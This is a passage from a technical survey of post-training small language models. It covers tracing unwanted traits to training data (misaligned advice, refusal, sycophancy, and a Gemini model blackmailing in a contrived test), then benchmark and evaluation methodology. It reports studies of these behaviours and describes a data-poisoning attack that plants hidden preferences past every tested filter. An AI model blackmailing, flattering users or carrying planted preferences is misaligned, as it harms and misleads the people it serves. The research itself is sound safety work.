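Rosser and colleagues trained the probe on synthetic responses with and without the trait. The activation method compares how SFT changed the model's states on the test questions with how it changed them on each training example.

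Random deletion lowered the rate by almost five points even though half of the remaining data was still harmful, so the control is necessary. EK-FAC lowered it by a further 1.8 points, a difference small enough to be chance. EK-FAC also deleted more harmful examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so the harmful examples can't all have mattered equally.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing examples on Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter SFT model. They fine-tuned it on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no harmless data, and trained 12 models for each filter to average out chance. With all the examples, about 45% of the answers were misaligned. Deleting a random 20% of the examples barely changed this, while deleting the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%. Deleting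 the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%.

WildGuard, the classifier that Ai2 used to detect refusals, did much worse at this task. Deleting the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. It had correctly recognized all of them as harmful, but that is little help in finding the ones that do the most damage. The LLM judge had an easier problem when it got the perfect result in the table, because half of that dataset was harmless and it only had to tell the halves apart.

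Even with the best ranking, a five-point drop leaves a model that still gives bad answers 40% of the time, and training on just 5% of the examples brought back roughly the full effect. The scores worked best on the model that produced them. Scores from other Qwen, Llama and Olmo models helped less, so a developer can't fully rely on a ranking that someone else has published.

One encouraging result on ordinary chat data comes from *Concept Influence*. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the OpenAssistant conversations raised its MT-Bench result from 38% to 67%, but also raised the share of harmful outputs by about 2%. Training on only the "safest" 5% of the conversations, as ranked with a persona vector, gave the same ability and a substantially lower malice score. This is modest support for the method, because the increase in harmful outputs was small and small subsets can match a full dataset without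 clever selection.

### Broad traits that survive deletion

A finished chat model has many habits that nobody deliberately put into the data. Rosser and colleagues looked for these in Olmo 3. To keep the cost down, they trained the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter model with a rank-64 LoRA on a sample of 25,000 examples, about 1% of Dolci Think. They then picked traits that had become more common, including bold type, presenting both sides of a question, validating the user's feelings and refusing. For each trait, they wrote 100 test questions and a scoring guide.

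They deleted the top-scoring 10% of the examples for each trait, retrained, and repeated this with 25%. They used the same scoring methods that had worked on the financial advice, but with every method the result was generally no better than random deletion, and sometimes worse. For both-sides framing, they also used the judge's scores to delete more and more of the data. The trait declined, but no faster than when they deleted examples at random.

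Deleting 10% of the examples did not stop the model from telling people that their feelings were valid, although this behaviour had seemed easy to remove. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", so the deletion was more than fifty times the size needed to include them all.

The next experiment made the failure less surprising. Rosser and colleagues trained the same starting model on coding problems alone and, separately, on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the traits still appeared. If training on coding problems can make a model present both sides of a political question, a filter for political balance will not detect the cause.

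They also tried editing the examples instead of removing them. Bold type is the easiest trait to locate because double asterisks mark it, so they deleted all of these markers from the bold examples and retrained. The share of responses with bold type did not fall.

This last result is in doubt. A commenter on the post attempted a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing the markers from the right examples did reduce bold type. The commenter thought the original experiment edited only the coding data, although the post describes a wider change. The commenter also found bold type in 69% of the starting model's responses, compared with 29% in the original study. A higher starting rate leaves much less bolding for SFT to have taught. The replication used different questions and, as the commenter admitted, may have been subtly off. It is better not to rely much on the result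 until someone repeats the experiment with published code.

The main result is better supported, since it covers several traits and scoring methods, but it comes from a short training run. The small LoRA model responded in the character of an assistant in 49% of the tests, compared with 98% for Ai2's released SFT model. A longer run on the full mixture might teach some traits more specifically, and deleting examples might then reduce those traits more effectively.

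### Why refusal is different

Refusal was the exception in the same study. Deleting the top-scoring examples reduced it more than random deletion did. Rosser and colleagues then added the examples with the highest refusal scores to the coding-only training set, and the refusals came back.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Olmo 2 7B began to comply during DPO with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Deleting the 30,000 preference pairs that a probe ranked highest reduced this by 63%. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a smaller test with 200 examples of refusing and complying. Of three fine-tuned models, only the one trained without the pairs that human raters had judged misaligned beat the base model on both measures of correct refusal. Two raters agreed only moderately on which pairs were misaligned,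 so this test adds only a little evidence.

A likely reason is that refusing depends on a specific kind of prompt. Ordinary coding and mathematics data contain few harmful requests, so once the refusal examples are gone, little else in the mixture teaches the model to decline. Almost any example, however, can teach it to sound like a helpful assistant.

### A trait spread across preference pairs

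Sycophancy can be present throughout a dataset without being visible in individual examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions the models could answer, then pushed back with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong." They measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model did this 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

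The preference pairs contain no obvious cause of sycophancy, and they appear to discourage it. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations. A user corrects a fact in just 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, and in those the user was right to ask for a correction. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the chosen response just 10.6% of the time.

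Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with Goodfire's method and deleted up to 60,000 of them, nearly a quarter of the set, without reducing the sycophancy. They estimate that a random 75,000 pairs are enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could delete more than 70% of the data at random and the model would be just as sycophantic.

What did matter was which models had written the responses. Almost half of the pairs prefer Qwen3-32B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's, and the larger model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO rewards whatever makes the chosen responses more probable under one teacher than under the other. The natural measure of this difference is

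ln(chosen model's sycophancy rate ÷ rejected model's sycophancy rate)

which is ln 22.5 = 3.1 for this pair of teachers. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes it to −3.1. With the original labels, Olmo trained on these pairs gave in 35% of the time. With the labels swapped, it gave in 0.6% of the time, far less than before DPO. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the measure explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

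The experiment with swapped labels shows how completely the choice of teachers can control a trait that filtering didn't change, though nobody would train a chat model this way because it would also learn to prefer the weaker model's work. Pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from a pool of 23 models raised sycophancy less than half as much as the full set did, which adds to the reasons for using many generators given in the section on preference tuning. SFT on the chosen responses alone also had less than half of DPO's effect. The six other preference losses tested, including APO-zero, were at least as bad as DPO. SmolLM3's developers used APO-zero with the same two Qwen teachers, so SmolLM3 may well have become more sycophantic too.

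When preference data look clean and filters don't help, it would be useful to know before the full training run what a model will learn from them. Ai2 describes Goodfire's attempt, using Olmo's open data, to predict which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress.

### Replacing the teacher's responses

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal study that compares deletion and replacement on the same prompts. The training data were Olmo's, but the model was Gemini 3 Flash. That model is closed, so outsiders can't repeat the study, and it is much larger than the models in this field, so the results may not carry over to a model of 2 billion parameters.

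The team studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone and Olmo 3 lacks: date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026; blackmail in a contrived test scenario; and expressing distress when a user keeps saying that its answers are wrong. The team focused on SFT because, according to a companion post by Google DeepMind, Gemini models that had gone through only pretraining and SFT behaved very similarly to the finished models on a range of safety tests.

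The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and made four training sets. One kept the original responses by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the other three replaced them with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The pretrained Gemini 3 Flash kept its date confusion and its tendency to blackmail when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but largely lost both when trained on the original responses. The prompts were identical, so the responses must have caused the difference.

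They then looked for the responses that mattered. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. For these prompts they tried both deletion and replacement:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present |
| Deleted along with the prompts | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Removed |
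| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |

Blackmail followed the same pattern. Deleting the 540 prompts that had led to role-play did almost nothing, while replacing the responses to them removed the behaviour. The team thinks Gemini blackmails in the test because it tends to play along with a scenario, and that it learns this tendency from role-play.

In the second row of the table, the model trained on 9,266 Gemini responses that don't mention a date, and it still doubted the year. Something about those responses made date confusion likely, and only examples of the right behaviour on date prompts overrode it. Replacing bad examples with good ones shows the model how to behave on those prompts, while filtering them out leaves that unspecified.

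The finding that one small group of prompts controls the trait is less convincing for blackmail than for date confusion. Olmo 3 rarely identifies the opportunity for blackmail in the test scenario, so its low score partly reflects a lack of ability. The score was also sensitive to almost every change the team made. Adding Gemini's responses on 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, less than 1% of the set, increased it.

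The same experiment is practical for a small model. A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour can collect the few hundred prompts where it could appear and have a teacher model answer them. The developer can then compare two short training runs, one with the teacher's answers in place of the originals and one with those examples deleted. The teacher must lack the behaviour, so the developer should test the teacher for it first.

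### Rival explanations

Google DeepMind's team listed several explanations for why filtering failed, and the experiments above bear on each. More than one may be correct, because different traits may persist for different reasons.

The simplest possibility is that filters miss mild examples. A response that hedges slightly about a date may be too weak for a judge to flag, but thousands of them could add up. When the Gemini team replaced Olmo's responses with Gemini's at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share replaced, as expected if each response contributed a little. This explanation is harder to apply to coding exercises that teach a model to validate feelings. Blank and colleagues' judge also found slightly less agreement in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, so if the student learned from mild sycophancy in the chosen responses, the judge couldn't recognize it.

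Subliminal learning is another possibility. In a 2025 experiment, a model that had been told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect occurred when both models started from the same weights and almost disappeared when they came from different families. This counts against subliminal learning here, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and the student's traits also tended to follow those of Kimi and GLM when these were the teachers. The student was also less confused about dates than its teachers but blackmailed more, so it did not simply copy their rates.

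A related effect does cross model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that plants a hidden preference, for example for a politician, in an ordinary-looking instruction dataset. Student models still acquired the preference after the team deleted every example that mentioned its subject. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data reliably stopped this, including an LLM judge given a full description of the attack and having a different model paraphrase every response. In the main tests, the filters caught less than 6% of the planted examples.

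The strength of the effect varied unpredictably. Llama-3.1-8B named one planted subject as its favourite in 74% of answers and another in 40%, while Qwen3-14B named them in 96% and 12%. Models trained on clean data never did. Paraphrasing or mixing in more clean data often weakened the effect. Draganov and colleagues suggest that language models learn similar associations in pretraining, so faint patterns of wording affect them all in the same way. This explanation fits the Gemini results better than the original form of subliminal learning does. But an attacker's data are designed to convey one preference, and it's uncertain how much of an ordinary teacher's influence works this way. Asking the trained model directly about its preferences exposed the simple form of the attack every time, so testing the finished model is a better defence than inspecting the data.

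According to the persona explanation, a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer, and SFT narrows these down to an assistant that would plausibly have written all the responses. The model then takes on the rest of that assistant's character, including traits that no example shows. This explanation fits the coding-only runs well, as it does emergent misalignment, where training on bad advice about one subject seems to bring out a generally malicious character. It also explains why deletion fails, because the same assistant would plausibly have written the remaining examples.

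Two behaviours that seem unrelated can share a cause inside the model that searching the text for either behaviour would not reveal. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, found some evidence of this when they examined an OpenAI model trained on false health information and another that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same internal feature, linked to provocative and extreme language, ranked highest in both cases. Artificially strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

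In the Gemini study, two of the three traits depended on the teacher, but the third, distress, hardly did. This contradicts a simple version of the persona explanation, in which the model either adopts a single "Gemini character" or doesn't, because all three traits should then have appeared and disappeared together.

Distress fits a different explanation, that the SFT prompts leave the behaviour untrained. It fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's, regardless of the source of the responses. Olmo's prompts may include few conversations in which a user keeps rejecting the answer, so the model would fall back on earlier training. Alternatively, Gemini's prompts may be unusually likely to provoke frustration. The team didn't test which explanation is right. Neither can be the main cause of date confusion or blackmail, which changed while the prompts stayed the same.

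The last possibility is that pretraining had already established the trait, so deleting SFT examples can't remove it. This again can't be true of date confusion or blackmail, since changing the teacher removed them. The case is much stronger for Olmo, whose mid-training included the Tülu 3 data and a lot of other assistant-style text. Rosser and colleagues took responses from the finished SFT model, cut them off just before a trait appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. For most traits, it continued in much the same way.

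Only validating feelings and refusing turned out to be new. Of the two, only refusing responded to deletion, so earlier training can't fully explain which behaviours do. To test the role of mid-training, they repeated the SFT on a model that had not gone through it. This model needed four times as much training to behave like an assistant, and ended up with mostly the same traits. But training it on one narrow subject reproduced those traits less well than it had in the mid-trained model. That is what one would expect if mid-training builds much of the assistant's character and SFT mainly brings it out.

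A character formed in mid-training seems to best explain Olmo's general habits. The evidence suggests that the two Gemini traits that followed the teacher, and sycophancy after DPO, come from something in the responses that is spread too thinly for any current filter to catch. Nobody has yet identified what it is.

### Training against an inherited view

A developer who has a model's weights but not its training data cannot remove examples from that data. Nous Research, an American company that adapts open-weight models, faced this problem with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which often gave the Chinese government's account of political subjects as fact. *Introducing Arete-27B* (Nous Research, 2026) describes how the company used new responses to train the model out of this behaviour. The model has 27 billion parameters, more than those covered here, but the method would work the same way on a small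 one.

The teacher was Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab. Nous Research chose it partly to avoid the restrictions on using a closed model's output, and rejected Nemotron 3 Ultra after finding problems in its answers about China. According to Razzaq's MarkTechPost article on the release (2026), the data cover 34,878 prompts on seven topics, and 29,236 of Inkling's responses passed the checks. Training ran for two epochs of SFT on about 53 million tokens, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. It updated all the language model's weights at a peak learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

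To measure the result, Nous Research wrote 803 prompts on subjects such as freedom of expression, surveillance and democracy, and removed overlapping prompts from the training data. Each test prompt came with two to four facts from a published source. Grok 4.7 checked which facts an answer stated, missed or contradicted, and whether the answer adopted the official line as its own. Grok had to quote the offending phrase, so an answer that only reported the government's position didn't count as adopting it.

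| | Qwen3.8-27B | Arete-27B | Inkling (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that adopt the official line | 22% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Facts, from 0 to 5 | 2.32 | 2.98 | 3.96 |

On freedom of expression, the share of answers giving the official line fell from 60% to 1%. General ability hardly changed, going from 65.8% to 65.6% on the company's own Hermes Bench. The facts improved less than the framing. Arete still scored zero for facts on 216 of the 803 prompts, down from 359, meaning it stated none of the facts or contradicted at least one. A few tens of millions of tokens seem to be enough to change how a model presents a subject, but not to give it all of the teacher model's knowledge.

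The evaluation tests for one government's framing, so it can't detect any slant of Inkling's own. Nous Research describes the aim as reinforcing Western values, and a developer who wanted a neutral model would need to test for bias in several directions. The training and test prompts also cover similar topics. Nous Research cites studies in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when the context suggested they were working for an American organization, and it doesn't claim to have fixed every behaviour of this kind. The 803 political questions can't show whether the old view persists elsewhere in the model, as date confusion persisted in responses that never mention a date.

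The released data include Qwen's own response to every prompt as well as Inkling's. Anyone with enough computing power could fine-tune the model on each set, using Qwen's responses as a control, to measure how much of the change comes from the new teacher. Someone could also use the same data with a smaller Qwen model to compare replacing all the responses with replacing only those that adopt the official line.

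## Measuring the effect of a change in the recipe

Most changes to an SFT mixture move a small model's average score by a point or two. Rerunning the same recipe, or just re-evaluating the same model, can move the score on a single test by about as much. Before crediting a gain to the change, a developer has to rule out other causes and use tests sensitive enough to detect a difference that small.

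### Designing an ablation

Suppose a filter removes 20,000 of 100,000 examples. If a developer trains on each set for one epoch, the filtered run makes a fifth fewer updates, and any difference in results could come from the shorter training. A better test compares the 80,000 remaining examples with 80,000 random ones, since random subsets often do as well as carefully selected ones. Both runs should start from the same base model and use the same chat template, settings and number of steps. With packing, two sets of 80,000 examples can still take different numbers of steps, because a filter that tends to keep long responses leaves more tokens. The developer can then stop both runs at the same step.

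Hugging Face almost always runs post-training ablations on the base model it plans to release, because it finds that behaviour depends too much on the model. Ai2 used older Olmo 2 models for its Olmo 3 data ablations and assumed that the results would carry over.

One run of each recipe is rarely enough to measure the effect of a change, because the finished model also depends on the random seed, which sets the order of the examples, among other things. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of the final scores across runs that differ only in their seeds. Since repeated runs take a lot of compute, it also proposes estimating the noise from the standard deviation across the last few checkpoints of one run. If those checkpoints score 50.1, 50.9, 49.8, 50.6 and 50.2, the noise is about 0.4 points. This estimate was designed for pretraining and probably understates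 the noise in SFT, where a decaying learning rate leaves the last checkpoints almost identical.

*DataFlex-RL* (2026) compares ways of choosing prompts for reinforcement learning, but its design would suit an SFT study just as well. The researchers ran every method with the same twelve seeds and compared the runs seed by seed. Three methods changed the shares of mathematics, logic and science prompts during training. They beat a fixed, equal mixture by 0.16, 0.45 and 0.61 points, but all three 95% intervals included zero. The interval for the largest gain ran from −0.02 to 1.25, which implies that the gain varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 1 point. With only three seeds, the same standard deviation would give an interval of about ±2.5 points, so a three-seed study would be unlikely to detect an effect this small.

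The tests also have to be ready before training starts. Hugging Face had no working version of RULER, the long-text test, until a few days before SmolLM3's release, and says this was a mistake.

### Tests kept out of development

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many recipes, its score tends to overstate how good it is. If ten recipes are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will score 1.5 points too high on average. The developer can avoid this by using one set of tests to choose the recipe and another to report results.

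Lambert and colleagues did this for Tülu 3. They paired a development test for each skill with an unseen test, which they used only to evaluate finished models. The 8-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

| Skill | Development test | After SFT | Final | Unseen test | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 | 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BBH | 67.9 | 66.0 | AGIEval | 56.2 | 59.3 |
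| Mathematics | MATH | 31.5 | 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 35.4 |
| Code | HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | BigCodeBench | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Precise instructions | IFEval | 72.8 | 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 24.3 |
| Average | | 64.9 | 68.8 | | 29.9 | 32.4 |

Both averages rose, so the later training stages also improved scores that the developers were not watching. But the MATH score rose by 12.2 points and the score on the unseen mathematics test by only 3.1. Lambert and colleagues mainly blame formatting. The model had learned to write in LaTeX, as MATH often requires, and kept doing so on the other test, where it disrupted the model's reasoning and made its answers harder to extract. The fall on BigCodeBench amounts to six of 148 problems.

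The unseen tests were most useful in an ablation of the persona data. Removing these data lowered the SFT model's IFEval score by 19 points, as described earlier, but its score on IFEval-OOD, which uses 52 other types of constraint, went from 17.6 to 18.0. The persona data seem to have taught the model IFEval's own 25 types of constraint, rather than how to follow precise instructions in general. A developer with only IFEval would have concluded that they taught the general skill.

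The set of tests also has to cover every skill that matters. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, selecting examples improved scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset did best on IFEval.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) recommends that all developers keep some tests unseen and declare which ones. But an unseen test becomes a development test as soon as its results influence the next version of the recipe.

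### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval needs no judge because a short program can verify whether a response follows the instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents its 541 prompts, which contain instructions such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. One prompt asks for a funny name for a new time zone. The name must include the word "time", and the model must first repeat the request word for word.

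There are four ways to compute the score. Strict scoring checks the response as it stands. Loose scoring also tries versions without the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold type, and passes the response if any version complies. This avoids failing a good response because it opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a response that exceeds a word limit, because removing a line shortens it. Either method can count individual instructions or whole prompts, and a prompt passes only if the model follows every instruction in it. If a model follows two of three instructions in one prompt and the only instruction in another, it scores 75% by instruction and 50% by prompt.

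IFEval reports strict and loose accuracy, each by prompt and by instruction. GPT-4's four scores ranged from 76.9% to 85.4% in 2023. Lambert and colleagues use loose accuracy by prompt, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* averages all four scores, so their figures aren't comparable.

Because IFEval has only 25 types of instruction, developers can easily train for it. By mid-2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types of instruction and 300 prompts. One instruction is to keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench at the time.

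Pyatkin and colleagues also trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO model with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for satisfying constraints. The training used IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which is in IFBench. The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, so some of the skill carried over to new constraints. But its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. After this training, models tend to prioritize the constraint over the recipe. A program can check for repeated words, but not whether the recipe is usable.

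*LIFT* (2026) introduces a benchmark that also checks the content of a response and has instructions that apply to only part of it, whereas those in IFEval and IFBench apply to the whole response. The benchmark comes with a training set, which is useful to developers but may soon make high scores as hard to interpret as IFEval's.

### Judges and votes

Programs can't check whether advice is sensible, so other tests use an LLM judge or human voters. MT-Bench, from 2023, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates every response from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts with no follow-ups. An LLM judge compares the model's response to each prompt with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins.

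In Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, people type their own prompts, see two anonymous responses and vote for one. The site converts the votes into ratings under which one model beats another with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time.

A good LLM judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. For Tülu 3's unseen tests, Lambert and colleagues built HREF, which covers 11 kinds of task and has human-written reference responses. Its scoring procedure, which mostly uses Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, agreed with human judgments 69.4% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 67% of the time. Random disagreements largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts, but a preference for long responses consistently favours the model that writes them.

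LLM judges can strongly favor longer responses. The MT-Bench paper padded responses by rewording items in a list and adding them again, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. But length affects GPT-4's judgments too. When the Length-Controlled AlpacaEval paper compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself, instructions to be concise lowered its win rate from 50% to 22.9%, and instructions to give more detail raised it to 64.3%.

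### What length control corrects

Length control fits a formula to the judge's decisions and then removes the part that depends on length. In simplified form:

probability of winning = σ(quality + bias × length difference)

where σ is the function from the DPO loss. Suppose a model's quality term is −0.2, the bias is 0.6 and the model's responses are longer than the baseline's by 0.8 on the formula's scale. The predicted win rate is σ(−0.2 + 0.48) = 57%. With the length difference set to zero, it is σ(−0.2) = 45%. The model now loses to the baseline, although the judge preferred it more often than not.

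In the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, length control narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation is good evidence that length control helps, although Arena voters have biases of their own. The correction doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so a model whose responses are longer because they are more complete loses some credit. It also doesn't correct for other habits, such as using headings or flattery.

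In August 2024, Arena's operators adjusted their rating formula to account for response length and the use of headings, lists and bold type. Length had by far the largest effect. With this adjustment, GPT-4o mini dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Hugging Face still treats arena votes as weak evidence, because voters tend to reward sycophancy and flowery language over usefulness.

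The simplest safeguard in an ablation is to report the average response length beside every judged score. If a new dataset raises the win rate by four points and makes responses 40% longer, the developer should shorten the responses, for example with a system message, and run the comparison again.

### Which tests are still informative

Lambert, in *Lecture 12*, of a 2026 course on post-training, places MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena in the "chat era" of 2022 and 2023. They have aged differently:

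| Test | Use for a small chat model in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| IFEval | Useful in SFT runs that start from a base model, but weak for ranking finished models |
| IFBench | A better test of whether instruction following carries over to new constraints |
| MT-Bench | Mainly for comparison with models from 2023 and 2024 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Useful for comparing two runs with the same judge and similar response lengths |
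| Arena-Hard v2 | A harder alternative to AlpacaEval |
| Arena votes | Feedback on finished models, too slow for ablations |

*RISE-RL* (August 2026) still uses Arena-Hard v2 to compare training methods on Qwen3-4B. Ai2 kept AlpacaEval 2 for Olmo 3 but replaced the GPT-4 Turbo judge with GPT-4.1, which it considers more reliable and which cut the cost by about 90%. Olmo 3's scores therefore aren't comparable with Tülu 3's. Ai2 admits that it dislikes the style that scores well on such tests but values the attention a high score brings.

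### The noise in one comparison

In the TuluTalk trial, SmolLM2-1.7B scored 49.2% on IFEval with one version of the mixture and 52.5% with the next. The standard error shows how much a score would vary if the test had different prompts of the same kind. For a share p of n prompts, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.492 × 0.508 / 541) = 0.021

or about 2.1 points, and it is practically the same for the other score. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3 points. The gap of 3.3 points is therefore only about one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much more than a quarter of the time.

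This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for both and some are too hard for both, and neither kind helps to tell the models apart. A paired test counts only the prompts on which one model succeeds and the other fails. The gap of 3.3 points is about 18 prompts, and the standard error of that count is roughly the square root of the number of prompts on which the models differ:

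| Prompts on which the models differ | Only the higher-scoring model succeeds | Only the other succeeds | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 144 | 126 | 1.1 |
| 160 | 89 | 71 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 39 | 21 | 2.3 |

The top row shows what to expect from two unrelated models. Two versions of the same base model trained on similar data usually succeed and fail on many of the same prompts, so they belong further down the table. In the bottom row, the same 3.3 points would be fairly good evidence of a real difference. The test uses the saved result for each prompt and requires no extra computation.

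A paired test compares two fixed checkpoints. It can show that one follows IFEval's instructions better than the other, but two runs of the same recipe with different seeds may also differ by that much. To show that the recipe caused the difference, the developer has to repeat the training with different seeds.

### Repeating the evaluation

Models that pick tokens at random, as reasoning models usually do, score differently each time. During Olmo 3's development, Ai2 evaluated 14 models three times each, and Lambert gives the average standard deviations:

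| Test | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 |
| IFEval | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 responses per problem | 0.54 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of 10 runs | 0.29 |
| MATH | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 0.22 |

Lambert regards a gap of about 1 point between two companies' announcements as noise. On GPQA, larger gaps can also be noise, because the difference between two single evaluations has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, 1.4 times that of one evaluation. In *RISE-RL*, repeated GPQA evaluations of the same checkpoint varied by 1.09 to 2.92 points, depending on the model and method. Batch size and the way the software splits a model across GPUs also affect scores, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so both arms of an ablation should run on the same set-up.

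Developers can make scores less noisy by averaging over several responses to each question or over several tests. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face generated 64 responses to each AIME problem and 8 to each GPQA question. In *H-Scale* (2026), a study of model compression, scores on single tests varied by up to 1.00 point between runs, while averages over five or eight tests varied by at most 0.37 points.

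Sampling more responses per question doesn't make up for having few questions, and AIME has only 30. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), scores averaged over 32 responses per problem still varied by 0.7 to 1.2 points between repeats. That variation comes only from generating responses and doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of problems. If a model always solves the same 15 problems and never solves the others, every repeat gives 50%, but the standard error from the choice of problems is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. A three-point gain on AIME 2025 therefore might not appear on another year's problems.

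### Floor effects

A test can also be too hard to show a difference. When Djuhera and colleagues compared Tülu 3 and SmolTalk, SmolLM2-1.7B scored 1.83% on HumanEval after training on either mixture. It solved three problems, compared with one for the base model. With three successes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 5%, so one mixture could be several times better than the other at teaching code without the test showing it. HumanEval was not too hard for Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 34.8% to well over 50% with either mixture.

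Averaging scores across tests hides the problem. Two of the 14 tests in that study are HumanEval and its stricter version, HumanEval+, and for SmolLM2 each contributed 1.83 to both averages.

An easier test is the best remedy. Another is to give the model more attempts. If it writes n programs for a problem and c of them work, the chance that a random k of them include a working one is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

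where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one working program in ten, pass@1 is 0.1 and pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. More attempts lift a weak model off the floor, but they also change the meaning of the score. Lambert and colleagues report 86.2% on HumanEval for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the Tülu 3 mixture, far above the 58.5% in Djuhera and colleagues' study. The main reason is presumably that they allow ten attempts instead of one.

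On multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, the floor is the score from guessing, not zero.

### Marin's evaluation policy

Marin, an open project that shares its experiments as they happen, is one of the few developers that publish rules for deciding whether one model is better than another. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how Marin applied these rules to Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active per token. Marin's *Evaluation Overview* lists three kinds of task that the project's software can run: multiple-choice questions, generated responses and agent tasks inside containers.

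The policy ranks all the models on every benchmark and averages each model's ranks, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores vary more widely. Snowball's mean rank was 8.13, slightly better than the 8.93 of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. A standard procedure, the Nemenyi test, gives the smallest gap that counts as significant:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where k is the number of models, N is the number of benchmarks, and q is a constant that grows slowly with k. For Snowball's comparison it was 4.14. The gap of 0.80 is less than a fifth of that, so the benchmarks can't tell the two models apart. Because the critical difference shrinks with the square root of N, a gap of 0.80 would only become significant with about 27 times as many benchmarks.

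Feuer concludes that Snowball is about as good as GPT-OSS. The result is consistent with that, but also with either model being considerably better. Ranks discard the size of each gap in scores, and the statistical test assumes the benchmarks are independent, although a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark usually does well on another.

Marin also ranks models after adjusting for the computation used to train them. Snowball came first in this ranking, with a mean rank of 5.18, but its lead over the second model wasn't significant, and Feuer calls the method immature. The team also used the policy during development. The released model came from a chain of SFT, reinforcement learning, preference tuning and merging steps with 14 models in all. Most of the checkpoints got worse on at least some benchmarks, so a rule that rejected every regression would have stopped the project early.

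### How much leaked questions raise a score

The direct effect of contamination is easy to bound:

increase = share of questions leaked × (score on them after the leak − score on them before)

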